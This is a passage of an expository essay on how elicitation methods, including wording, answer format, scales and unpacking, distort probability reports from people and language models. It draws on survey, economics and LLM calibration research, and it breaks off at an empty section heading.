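# How methods of eliciting beliefs distort them, in people and in AI systems

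## Beliefs, reports and how a distortion can be detected

Belief elicitation means finding out how probable a person or an AI system takes some claim to be. This probability can't be measured directly, so somebody has to ask for it, and the way of asking changes the answer. In an extreme case, from the public survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity goes extinct by 2100, while people from the same sample who had to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

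A degree of belief, or credence, is how probable a respondent takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The respondent may be a person or a language model, which is a program that produces text by predicting it. The elicitor is whoever asks, and the report is the respondent's answer. The elicitation protocol is the whole procedure that turns the belief into the report, including the wording, answer format, order, payment and setting. A distortion is a systematic difference that the protocol causes, either between report and belief or between two reports of one belief. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021), a review of how economists elicit beliefs, uses *p* for the true subjective probability and *r* for the reported one. The aim is to get *r* = *p*, but nobody can observe *p*, and even the respondent may not be aware of it.

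### Noise and distortion

A simple model of the situation is

$$r = f(b, m) + \varepsilon$$

where *b* is the belief, *m* the protocol, *f* the average report that this protocol produces from that belief, and ε random variation with mean zero. A protocol free of distortion has *f*(*b*, *m*) = *b* for every *b*. Someone who believes 0.30 and answers 0.25, 0.35 and 0.30 on three occasions is merely noisy. Someone with the same belief who answers 0.35, 0.45 and 0.40 is just as noisy and also 0.10 too high. Averaging *n* independent answers shrinks the noise by a factor of √*n* and leaves the distortion exactly where it was, which is why a very large survey can be very precise and still wrong.

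The belief never appears on its own in this equation. With a single protocol, any observed average is compatible with any belief, given a suitable *f*. A second protocol helps, because the difference *f*(*b*, *m*₁) − *f*(*b*, *m*₂) is measurable without knowing *b*, and it puts a floor under the worse of the two distortions. If two average reports lie a distance *d* apart, no belief can be closer than *d*/2 to both. The two extinction medians differ by a factor of 750,000. So if the typical respondent had one belief throughout, at least one of the medians misses it by a factor of √750,000, or about 870. (In percentage points the same argument gives a miss of at least 2.5, which sounds like nothing. Which scale matters depends on what somebody wants to do with the number.)

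Noise can also produce distortion near the ends of the scale. A person whose belief is 0.01 can err much further upwards than downwards, so careless answers will average above 0.01. Because ε has mean zero by definition, this upward shift has to be included in *f*, and a careless respondent can therefore look the same as a biased one.

### Five tests

Researchers have found several ways to work around the missing *b*, and the most direct is to set its value themselves. An experimenter shows people an urn with 30 red balls and 70 blue ones and asks how likely a red draw is. If someone reports 0.40, then *f*(*b*, *m*) − *b* is 0.10. None of the other tests can measure this difference directly. The test assumes that the respondent understood the urn, trusts the experimenter and has adopted 0.30 as a belief. Also, a protocol that elicits undistorted reports about an urn may behave differently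 when the question is about an election, where the respondent has to work out what to think before reporting it.

Where nobody knows the right answer, the elicitor can ask the same question in different forms and compare the responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built matched sets of decision problems to do this. In one version, the instruction is to act if the probability of an event exceeds one third. In another, missing a real case is described as twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, acting means taking a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. If *b* is the probability someone assigns to the event, a bet that wins *k* points or loses one has expected value *kb* − (1 − *b*). This is positive exactly when *b* > 1/(*k* + 1), so the threshold for *k* = 2 is one third. Anyone maximising expected points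 must therefore choose the same way in all three versions.

Systematic disagreement between such versions proves that at least one protocol distorts, but not which one. Agreement does not rule out distortion, because two wordings can push answers in the same direction. People can also dispute whether the versions are equivalent. A risk-averse respondent, for example, has a good reason to want better than fair terms before betting, and Smolin and Wilder decline to call such differences irrational.

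Another check that doesn't require knowing the right answers is whether a respondent's probabilities obey the probability axioms. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to language models making medical judgements. Suppose a respondent who does not know a patient's age gives a 40% chance that the patient is over sixty, a 20% risk of heart disease if so, and a 5% risk if not. The overall risk must then be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. If the respondent says 18% when asked directly, the answers are inconsistent, but the check doesn't identify the cause. The protocol may have distorted one of the four answers, or the respondent may sincerely hold beliefs that do not add up, a possibility the paper explicitly allows for. In its experiments, the models whose stated probabilities best matched their decisions were not reliably the ones that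 obeyed the axioms. Passing the check is also weak evidence that the answers are undistorted, since someone who gives 90% to a claim and 10% to its negation satisfies the axioms whatever the claim is.

Calibration compares reports with the world: of the claims that got 70%, about 70% should turn out true. It is the most popular of the five tests, and as a test for distortion it has a serious gap. The difference between a report and the actual frequency is the sum of two differences,

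$$r - \text{frequency} = (r - b) + (b - \text{frequency}),$$

and only the term *r* − *b* is the protocol's doing. A person with mistaken beliefs who reports them faithfully will be miscalibrated. A reviewer made a related point to Charness and colleagues: an experimenter who wants the most accurate report is after something different from one who wants the true belief, and the true belief may be the better target when the aim is to explain choices people have already made. Calibration becomes informative about protocols when the elicitor assigns people to them at random. The groups' beliefs are then alike on average, and if one group comes out better calibrated the protocol must be responsible. Two limits remain. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who answers 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about tomorrow. And calibration needs a large number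 of questions with known outcomes, which extinction by 2100 will never provide.

The last test is whether reports predict what the respondent does. In economic games, players can state how likely they think each of their opponent's moves is, and the experimenter can check whether they then choose the option that pays best given that belief. The studies that Charness and colleagues review mostly find that players do so 60% to 80% of the time. One of them, by Rey-Biel, found a rate of 69.4% in games where one player's gain is the other's loss and 64.9% in other games. Both rates are well above the one third expected from random choice among three options, but well below the 100% expected if players always acted on their stated beliefs.

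Actions can fail to match reported beliefs even when the reports are accurate. Charness and colleagues describe a gambler who knows a die is biased, says so truthfully, and still bets as if it were fair because the arithmetic is easier. Actions also depend on preferences, not just beliefs. Asking people about their beliefs can change how they act. In games where players contribute to a common pot, Croson found that eliciting beliefs lowered contributions, Gächter and Renner found that it raised them, and Wilcox and Feltovich found no difference. A respondent who wants to deceive can act consistently with false reports, and Yamin and colleagues concede that their tests would not detect this.

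### Is there a belief before the question?

So far we have assumed that *b* exists and that the protocol measures it with more or less error. Psychologists have long disagreed about the equivalent assumption for attitudes, and Koriat and Adiv (2011) describe the two sides. On the traditional view, an attitude is a stored link in memory between an object and an overall evaluation of it, and people answer a question by retrieving it. The rival view, which had been gaining support, is that people construct the judgement when asked, from whatever information is accessible at that moment.

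The classic evidence for construction comes from preferences. Many people who have to choose between two gambles pick the one with a high chance of a modest win, yet put a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large win. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, treated such reversals as failures of "procedure invariance", the principle that equivalent methods of asking should give the same ordering, and asked in what sense preferences exist if this principle fails. The argument also applies to probability judgments, though more strongly to some than to others. Most people have a ready answer for a coin toss. It seems much less likely that the college graduates in the extinction survey had either 5% or 1 in 15 million in mind before somebody asked.

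Patrick Suppes noted in *The measurement of belief* (1974) that almost everyone who works on the subject feels some unease at always asking for the next decimal place. An intermediate position addresses this by representing a belief with a lower and an upper probability. If a person's belief about an event is only as definite as "between 0.2 and 0.4", one protocol can elicit 0.25 and another 0.35 without either being wrong. This accounts for small discrepancies but does little to explain the extinction survey, where the interval would have to run from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 20.

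Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability in the 1920s and 1930s, tied degree of belief to betting so that it need not be treated as a hidden quantity. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if *A* is true and nothing otherwise. My degree of belief in *A* is the price at which I would as happily buy the ticket as sell it. If my degree of belief is *b*, buying at price *q* has expected value *b*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *b*)*q* = *b* − *q*, so I am indifferent when *q* = *b*. The account also explains why beliefs should obey the axioms of probability. Someone who would pay 0.60 for a ticket on *A* and 0.60 for a ticket on not-*A* would lose 0.20 whatever happened, because the pair costs 1.20 and always pays exactly 1.

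Critics have argued against equating degrees of belief with betting prices. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a monk who is indifferent to everything. He has no preferences and therefore no betting prices, but he can still think rain more likely than snow. They conclude that degree of belief is better treated as a basic concept than defined through choice. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), Eriksson and Rabinowicz argue that betting on something can affect whether it happens. Someone may be 90% sure of sleeping well tonight and reasonably refuse to bet a month's salary on it at those odds, because the stake would keep them awake. A betting price therefore tracks the belief that a proposition would be true if one bet on it.

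In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey moved away from the psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition within the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. A degree of belief is then whatever number fits the person's actions as a whole, and no single bet has to reveal it.

These views give "distortion" different meanings. If beliefs exist beforehand, a distortion is the error *f*(*b*, *m*) − *b*. If the betting price is the belief, a distortion is any departure of other reports from that price, and the bet itself cannot distort, which is hard to accept after the sleeping example. If the protocol helps to construct the belief, there may be no *b* to compare the report with. But the answers from two equivalent protocols still differ systematically, and the difference can still be measured. Anyone who calls one answer distorted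 then has to give a reason for preferring the other protocol, such as better calibration or better prediction of what people go on to do. Such a reason is enough for most practical purposes, since an elicitor has to pick a protocol either way.

### Language models as respondents

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain how a large language model works. It receives a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of existing text, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly.

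That leaves three places to look for a model's degree of belief. The first is the verbalized probability, the number the model writes when asked for one, such as "70%". The second is the token probability of "Yes" when the model is asked a yes-or-no question. This is the probability of a word, so it also depends on how people tend to phrase things. The third is the activations, the lists of numbers the network computes between prompt and output. Researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell from the activations alone whether the model is treating a statement as true.

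Some methods of eliciting beliefs from people fail with AI models. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model cannot collect on a bet, and that it is unclear whether it would care about the money if it could. However, an experimenter can ask a model the same question two hundred times without it remembering the earlier askings, so noise can be separated from distortion, which is rarely possible with people. Yamin and colleagues asked four model set-ups for probabilities on 200 medical cases per dataset, five times each, and then again with a prompt telling the models that a squared-error score would be used to judge the answer. Some gap between the answers to the two prompts was bound to appear even if the change of wording had no effect, because two independent answers that each scatter with standard deviation σ typically differ by about 1.4σ. For GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort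 and for DeepSeek R1, the gap was about as large as the spread among repeats of one prompt. For Llama 4 Scout it was substantially larger, so the change of wording moved the answers.

Whether there is a *b* at all is a more basic question for models than for people. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model belief-like.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe decodes be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The idea comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, under which an interpreter of an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, at least about obvious matters such as whether it is raining. The weakness of the accuracy requirement is that many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, coincide with truth on any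 set of settled questions.

Coherence requires measured beliefs to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value, and a method that works on two sentences should also work on their conjunction. Coherence can be checked even on questions nobody can answer, since the number of stars in the Milky Way is certainly either even or odd. But a method that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence can also pass a coherence check.

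Uniformity requires that a single decoding method work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This standard is admittedly pragmatic, since a model might track truth differently in every domain. It would then have beliefs of a sort, but nobody could decode its beliefs about a new topic.

Use requires that the representation help determine the output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation. If they push the internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain, it was probably relying on that representation.

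Interpretationism sets a different requirement. On this view, which Smolin and Wilder take from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the assumption that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Nothing particular has to be found inside. It is close in spirit to Ramsey's note, and it makes the existence of *b* something one can test from outputs alone. Smolin and Wilder put 16 prompts to each model for each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then asked whether a single number *z* per case could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision *j* their model is

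$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). This is the measurement model from above with *z* in the place of *b*, and with α and β describing what each prompt does to it. In the most capable models *z*, inferred from some of the answers, ranked the withheld ones correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Framing effects that were strong in weak models had largely disappeared in the strongest.

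They fix the scale of *z* by assuming that the probability the model writes down equals *z* on average, so verbalized probabilities are undistorted by construction. If a model overstated all its probabilities, the method would instead make its decisions look too cautious. Some protocol has to set the scale, and no amount of data on outputs can determine which one should.

Their results also complicate the idea that each model has a single *b*. They had a model reason about each of 30 cases per area in five separate runs, then sampled several probabilities from the end of each run. In the two models they tried this on, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, about half the variation among answers to the same case was due to which passage of reasoning preceded them. Much of the variation was the belief itself changing as the model reasoned, and differently in each run, though an analysis based on the prompt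 alone would count all of it as noise.

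## Percentages, odds, frequencies and other answer formats

The two extinction medians come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various catastrophes and argued about them. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. The graduates gave medians of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Neither number looked odd, since both fell between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

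Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the researchers suspected people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. They therefore gave the same respondents a list of ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a fair coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. With this list in front of them, the respondents gave median "1-in-X" answers of 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, both lower than the newborn's chance of becoming president.

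The median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both formats, 40% when the graduates answered in percentages and 50% in the second format. This comparison is rough, because the medians of two questions need not come from the same person. Still, the graduates seem to have had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of where on the probability scale to put any of them. If so, a percentage may mean little more than "low". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and put its chance of causing human extinction at around 15%.

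### What changed between the two questions

The answer format and the examples changed together, so the survey can't show which of them moved the answers. It fills two cells of a table that needs four:

| | No examples | Rare-event examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% | ? |
| "1 in X" | ? | 1 in 15 million |

An experimenter could separate the two causes by randomly assigning different people to each of the four cells. If the examples alone caused the lower answers, people who saw them and answered in percentages would also land near 1 in 15 million, which they would have to write as 0.0000067%. If the format alone was responsible, people using "1 in X" would give similarly low answers without seeing any examples. The experiment would need new respondents because the graduates had already answered once, and people who get the same question again with a list of very rare events might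 reasonably conclude that their first answer was too high.

There is evidence for both causes. When Karger's team repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list, which suggests that the examples acted as anchors. Karger thinks these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may only be trying to convey that the risk is very low. Psychologists have also tested the format by asking people about unlikely hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing people comparison risks did not weaken the effect.

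A well-known effect of ratios would, if anything, make answers in the "1 in X" format larger. In three experiments, Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an event less likely when they read its probability as "1 in 20" than as "10 in 200". Someone to whom 1 in 20 seems less likely than 5 in 100 would have to name a larger probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same sense of likelihood, but the graduates named a far smaller one.

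Whether experts are equally affected matters more for policy, because people quote their numbers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views that the question would influence less, and because superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Both points are plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the new format moved superforecasters by a factor of only 1,000 instead of 750,000, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000. Nobody at the institute had run the test on either group by September 2024, when Karger gave the interview. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the journal version of the tournament results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited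 ability to forecast rare or unprecedented events.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, set out the institute's plan to study this problem. People mostly treat very small probabilities as zero but overweight them when asked about them, so asking the question distorts the measurement. The institute wanted to find out whether top forecasters can give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether those answers are accurate in simulated worlds where the truth is known. It also wanted to try comparative questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. By the time of Karger's interview, his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and middling probabilities. Accuracy can be measured for events such as deaths from lightning because their true rates are roughly known. Early data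 from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. Even if it does, the best format for lightning may not be the best one for extinction, which has no record of past cases for people to recall.

### Boxes, sliders and fifty-fifty

Even when the unit stays the same, the way people enter their answers can affect what they answer. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The polls asked about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll, how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Respondents typed a number into a text box, moved a slider or pressed a button with a range on it. The overall mean was 24% and the median 11%, but the people with buttons gave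 substantially lower answers. One of the organisers, Nathan Young, suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

Part of the gap could also come from how ranges are converted to single numbers. To average the answers, researchers have to assign a number to a button for 5–25%. When AI Impacts calculated how far people moved, it used roughly the geometric mean of the range, which for this button is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, whereas the midpoint is 15%. If it treated the initial estimates the same way, the conversion alone would make the button answers look lower.

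Respondents then read an argument about AI risk and answered again. In the main poll 20% of them moved up, 15% moved down and 65% stayed put. People with sliders moved much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. That is noise from the device, and it would be easy to mistake for persuasion. (The organisers call the whole thing a small and scrappy poll, and they did no careful error checking.)

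People can also write a number without meaning it as a probability. Surveys that ask for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, often get suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this excess to the open-ended format, where some respondents who have no idea think "fifty-fifty" and write 50. The excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with explicit response options.

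A few such answers can badly distort the mean. Suppose 80 people out of 100 believe that a risk is 4% and say so, while 20 have no idea and write 50. The mean is then 13.2%, more than three times what anyone with an opinion believes. The median is still 4%, which is one reason to prefer medians here.

Some people who answer 50% mean it, so deleting every 50 would be a poor remedy. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, suggested asking people what they meant. They had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they did not know the chances. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, had tried to correct the data afterwards by redistributing the excess 50s across the scale. Preventing the excess seems simpler, and Bruine de Bruin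 and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, found fewer fifty-fifty answers with visual scales than with open-ended questions. Answers in every format correlated with people's health and health behaviour, slightly better with the visual scales. Respondents liked a visual linear scale best, whether or not they were good with numbers.

Most people who answer in percentages round to multiples of 5 or 10, and an outsider can't tell whether "30%" means 30% or "somewhere around a third". In 2010, the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed that researchers infer each person's rounding habit from their answers across the whole questionnaire, then read every answer as an interval. If someone answers everything in tens, their 30% could mean anything between 25% and 35%. If they also give answers like 32% and 7%, their 30% probably means something within half a point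 of 30%.

Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale, where it turns 52% into 50% and the errors tend to cancel across many respondents. It does much more harm near the ends, where rounding to the nearest 5 turns 3% into 5% and 2% into "impossible". In an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman reported that forecasters could make fine distinctions in almost every context he and his co-authors examined, and that precision helped most for very small probabilities.

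Rounding may also explain part of the extinction result, because each format has its own round numbers. Someone answering in percentages who means "very unlikely, but possible" will usually choose 1, 2, 5 or 10. In the "1 in X" format, the round answers include 1 in a thousand, 1 in a million and 1 in ten million, and most such answers are smaller than any percentage people normally write. The four-cell experiment would test this conjecture, which predicts a large drop even without examples.

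### Natural frequencies

In the cases so far, the format affects how people report a belief. It can also affect whether they arrive at a sensible one. The standard example is a medical test problem, here with numbers from Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. A disease affects 1% of people. The test detects 90% of those who have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. How likely is a person who tests positive to have the disease?

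In percentages the answer requires Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.009}{0.108} \approx 8.3\%$$

If 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, then someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of being ill. People often neglect the 1% and answer something much closer to 90%. The same problem can be stated in frequencies. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have it, 990 also test positive. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive are ill, which is 8.3%.

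Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people do better with the second version. Its counts are called natural frequencies because they are what someone would get by counting cases as they came in. The counts help because they already contain the base rate, so the respondent only has to divide 90 by 1,080. Rewriting the 90% as "90 out of 100" would not simplify the calculation, since the respondent would still have to factor in the base rate separately.

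Someone who answers 90% to the first version is most likely reporting a mistaken belief accurately. Natural frequencies therefore work differently from a better response scale. In the notation of the previous section, they change *b*, while a slider or a button mainly changes *f*.

Language models have less to gain from natural frequencies. Jhang gave such problems in both versions to six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. When the numbers were stated plainly, all six came so close to the right answers that there was almost no room for improvement.

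### Written probabilities and token probabilities

Language models have an answer format that human respondents lack. Besides asking for a verbalized probability, an elicitor can look up the token probability of "C" in a multiple-choice test and treat it as the model's confidence in C. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to compare the two measures in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but they had prompted the models to reason before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token probability of C as the final answer is close to 1 however doubtful the reasoning was, because it measures little more than whether the model will repeat what it just wrote.

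The researchers still compared verbalized probabilities with token probabilities for the three models whose token probabilities they could get (GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1). The two were about equally well calibrated, though the verbalized probabilities did slightly better. Token probabilities tended to be higher, as one would expect if the reasoning had already settled the answer. The models often wrote multiples of 5%, but fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were such multiples. So the rounding comes from how models write numbers, which they learned from people.

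Researchers can get around the repetition problem by showing the model a finished answer, asking whether it is true and reading the token probability of "True", a measure called P(True). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared P(True) with written percentages and with confidence expressed in words, and found that models were overconfident in their own answers. Showing a model its own answer is therefore not a neutral way to measure its confidence either.

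Michael and colleagues gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles from the law school admission test. In the main results, which use verbalized probabilities, the models were on average 88% confident and 79% correct. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

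One set, LifeEval, was designed to vary only difficulty. A model is told an American man's current age, guesses his age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability, so this comes close to the urn experiment. For the one-year margin, the models reported 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they reported 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Between the two margins, the reported probability rose by only 46 points, compared with 82 for the true probability.

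Noise can produce this pattern without any bias towards confidence. If stated confidence is only loosely related to difficulty, it will be too high when the true probability is low and too low when the true probability is high. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 0.48 for the six chat models.

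Reasoning models also rounded less. On LifeEval, 61.1% of their answers were multiples of 5%, against 91.4% for the chat models. But the share varied widely among reasoning models, from 18.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. About a fifth of all whole percentages are multiples of 5, so Gemini was not rounding to fives. It may have recalled the numbers instead. About 71% of its answers, and a similar share of DeepSeek R1's, showed clear signs of specific values from the life tables, and these two models rounded the least. For Claude Sonnet 4 the share was 0.3%. Recall doesn't explain everything, because only about a quarter of the Gemini answers that showed no trace of the tables were multiples of 5%, but there were just 35 such answers.

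A model that is well calibrated on one task may be poorly calibrated on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models, so an answer of "90%" helped identify which model had answered but not whether it was correct.

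### Smaller scales and weighted estimates

When a question contains several percentages, a respondent who can't combine them may repeat one of them. An unfamiliar scale might prevent this, since 90% has no obvious counterpart on a scale from 0 to 13. Jhang tested this idea in a preregistered experiment on four models without extended reasoning: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6. They answered base-rate problems set in short stories, using a scale from 0 to 100, 0 to 13 or 0 to 15.

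On the 0–100 scale, 40 of 128 responses (31%) repeated a percentage from the story, compared with 1 of 128 on one shorter scale and 2 of 128 on the other. But when converted back to percentages, answers on both shorter scales were 6.8 points further from the truth, and 8.2 and 11.5 points further when the stories gave frequencies. In an earlier exploratory run, by contrast, Qwen3-8B's average error had fallen from 33 points on the 0–100 scale to 21 on the 0–13 scale.

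Even the drop in copying may show only that the short scales stopped the models from writing the numbers down, not from using them. The smallest number in the frequency stories was 22, so nobody could have copied any of the numbers onto a scale that ended at 15. When Jhang converted all answers to percentages and counted those close to a number in the story, the scales did not differ detectably.

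Another popular idea is to ask for several estimates. People often do better by averaging two guesses than by making one, and a model can give five at once, each weighted by how likely it is to be right. When Jhang asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely a keen birdwatcher was to be a long-haul truck driver in a birdwatching club, it answered 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%, for a weighted mean of 1.9%.

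With the four smaller models, Jhang separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. One task was the base-rate problem. The other was a weighted average: if 60% of people are in a group with a 50% success rate and 40% are in a group with a 40% success rate, the overall rate is 46%. Half of these questions gave failure rates instead, and the "framing gap" is the difference that this made to the answers. All figures are in percentage points:

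| | One estimate | Arithmetic written out | Several estimates | Several with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, base-rate problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error, weighted averages | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Framing gap | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. The increases came almost entirely from changes in the estimates themselves, not from the weighted averaging. When Jhang averaged the same responses without their weights, the results changed by less than 0.07 points. Nobody knows why the request changed the estimates, since the experiment recorded only outputs.

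Using several estimates instead of one made the base-rate answers worse and the weighted averages better, though the improvement came largely from Gemma. Answers were most accurate when the models wrote out the arithmetic. The models could evidently do the sums, and most of the error in the other columns probably comes from formats that left no room for doing them. This limits what we can learn about belief from these results.

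Requiring probabilities to add up can also increase error. For questions with three possible answers, Jhang found an average error of 8.67 points when the prompt told the models to make their probabilities sum to 100%. The error was 7.40 points when the prompt left out that instruction and a program rescaled the probabilities afterwards, but the models did not pick the right answer detectably more often.

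Models that reason before answering were much less sensitive to the answer format. In the exploratory runs, gpt-oss-120b's average error stayed below half a point on every scale and in every layout. The main study, which also included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, consisted of 45 preregistered tests of format effects and other biases. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in some direction, but only one of those effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided in advance would matter.

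gpt-oss-120b was again the exception. Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. The answer should be 100%, but asking gpt-oss-120b for five weighted estimates instead of one moved its answer about 10 points further from 100%. No estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five lowers their average. The same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer about 4 points closer.

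## Which possibilities the question lists and which quantity it asks for

Someone who asks for beliefs as percentages still has to decide which possibilities to name and how finely to divide them. They can also choose whether to ask for the probability of a given outcome or the outcome that has a given probability. All of these choices affect people's answers, although they should not affect the answers of a respondent whose beliefs obey the probability axioms.

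### Naming the parts of a category

People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. A description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

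$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

The theory's main assumption is that naming the parts of a category, or "unpacking" it, raises its support, because people are less likely to overlook a cause of death when the question names it. Suppose "natural causes" has support 6 and "unnatural causes" has support 2. The judged probability of a natural death is then 6/8, or 75%. If the question instead lists heart disease (4), cancer (3) and other natural causes (2), the support for natural causes rises to 9 and the probability to 9/11, or 82%. Unpacking the alternative lowers the probability. If only unnatural causes are unpacked, and naming accidents, suicide and homicide raises their support from 2 to 4, the probability of a natural death falls to 6/10, or 60%.

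With only two hypotheses, the formula makes the two probabilities sum to 1 whatever the supports are. With three or more, separate judgments should sum to more than 1, because people compare each hypothesis with a vague remainder. Suppose three suspects are equally plausible, each with support 1. Someone judging the first suspect compares them with "somebody else", which may have a support of only 1.6 instead of 2. The judged probability is then 1/2.6, or 38%, and three such judgments add up to 115%. Tversky and Koehler found both patterns, and the excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

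A question that mentions cancer may raise estimates by hinting that cancer is a common cause of death. To avoid such hints, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The prediction that people's probabilities for two complementary hypotheses sum to 1 has held up less well. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the sum was more than 1 in some cases and less than 1 in others. They suggest that people treat the hypothesis in the question differently from its rival. If so, someone eliciting beliefs can't safely get the probability of a claim by asking about its negation and subtracting from 1.

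### How many categories there are

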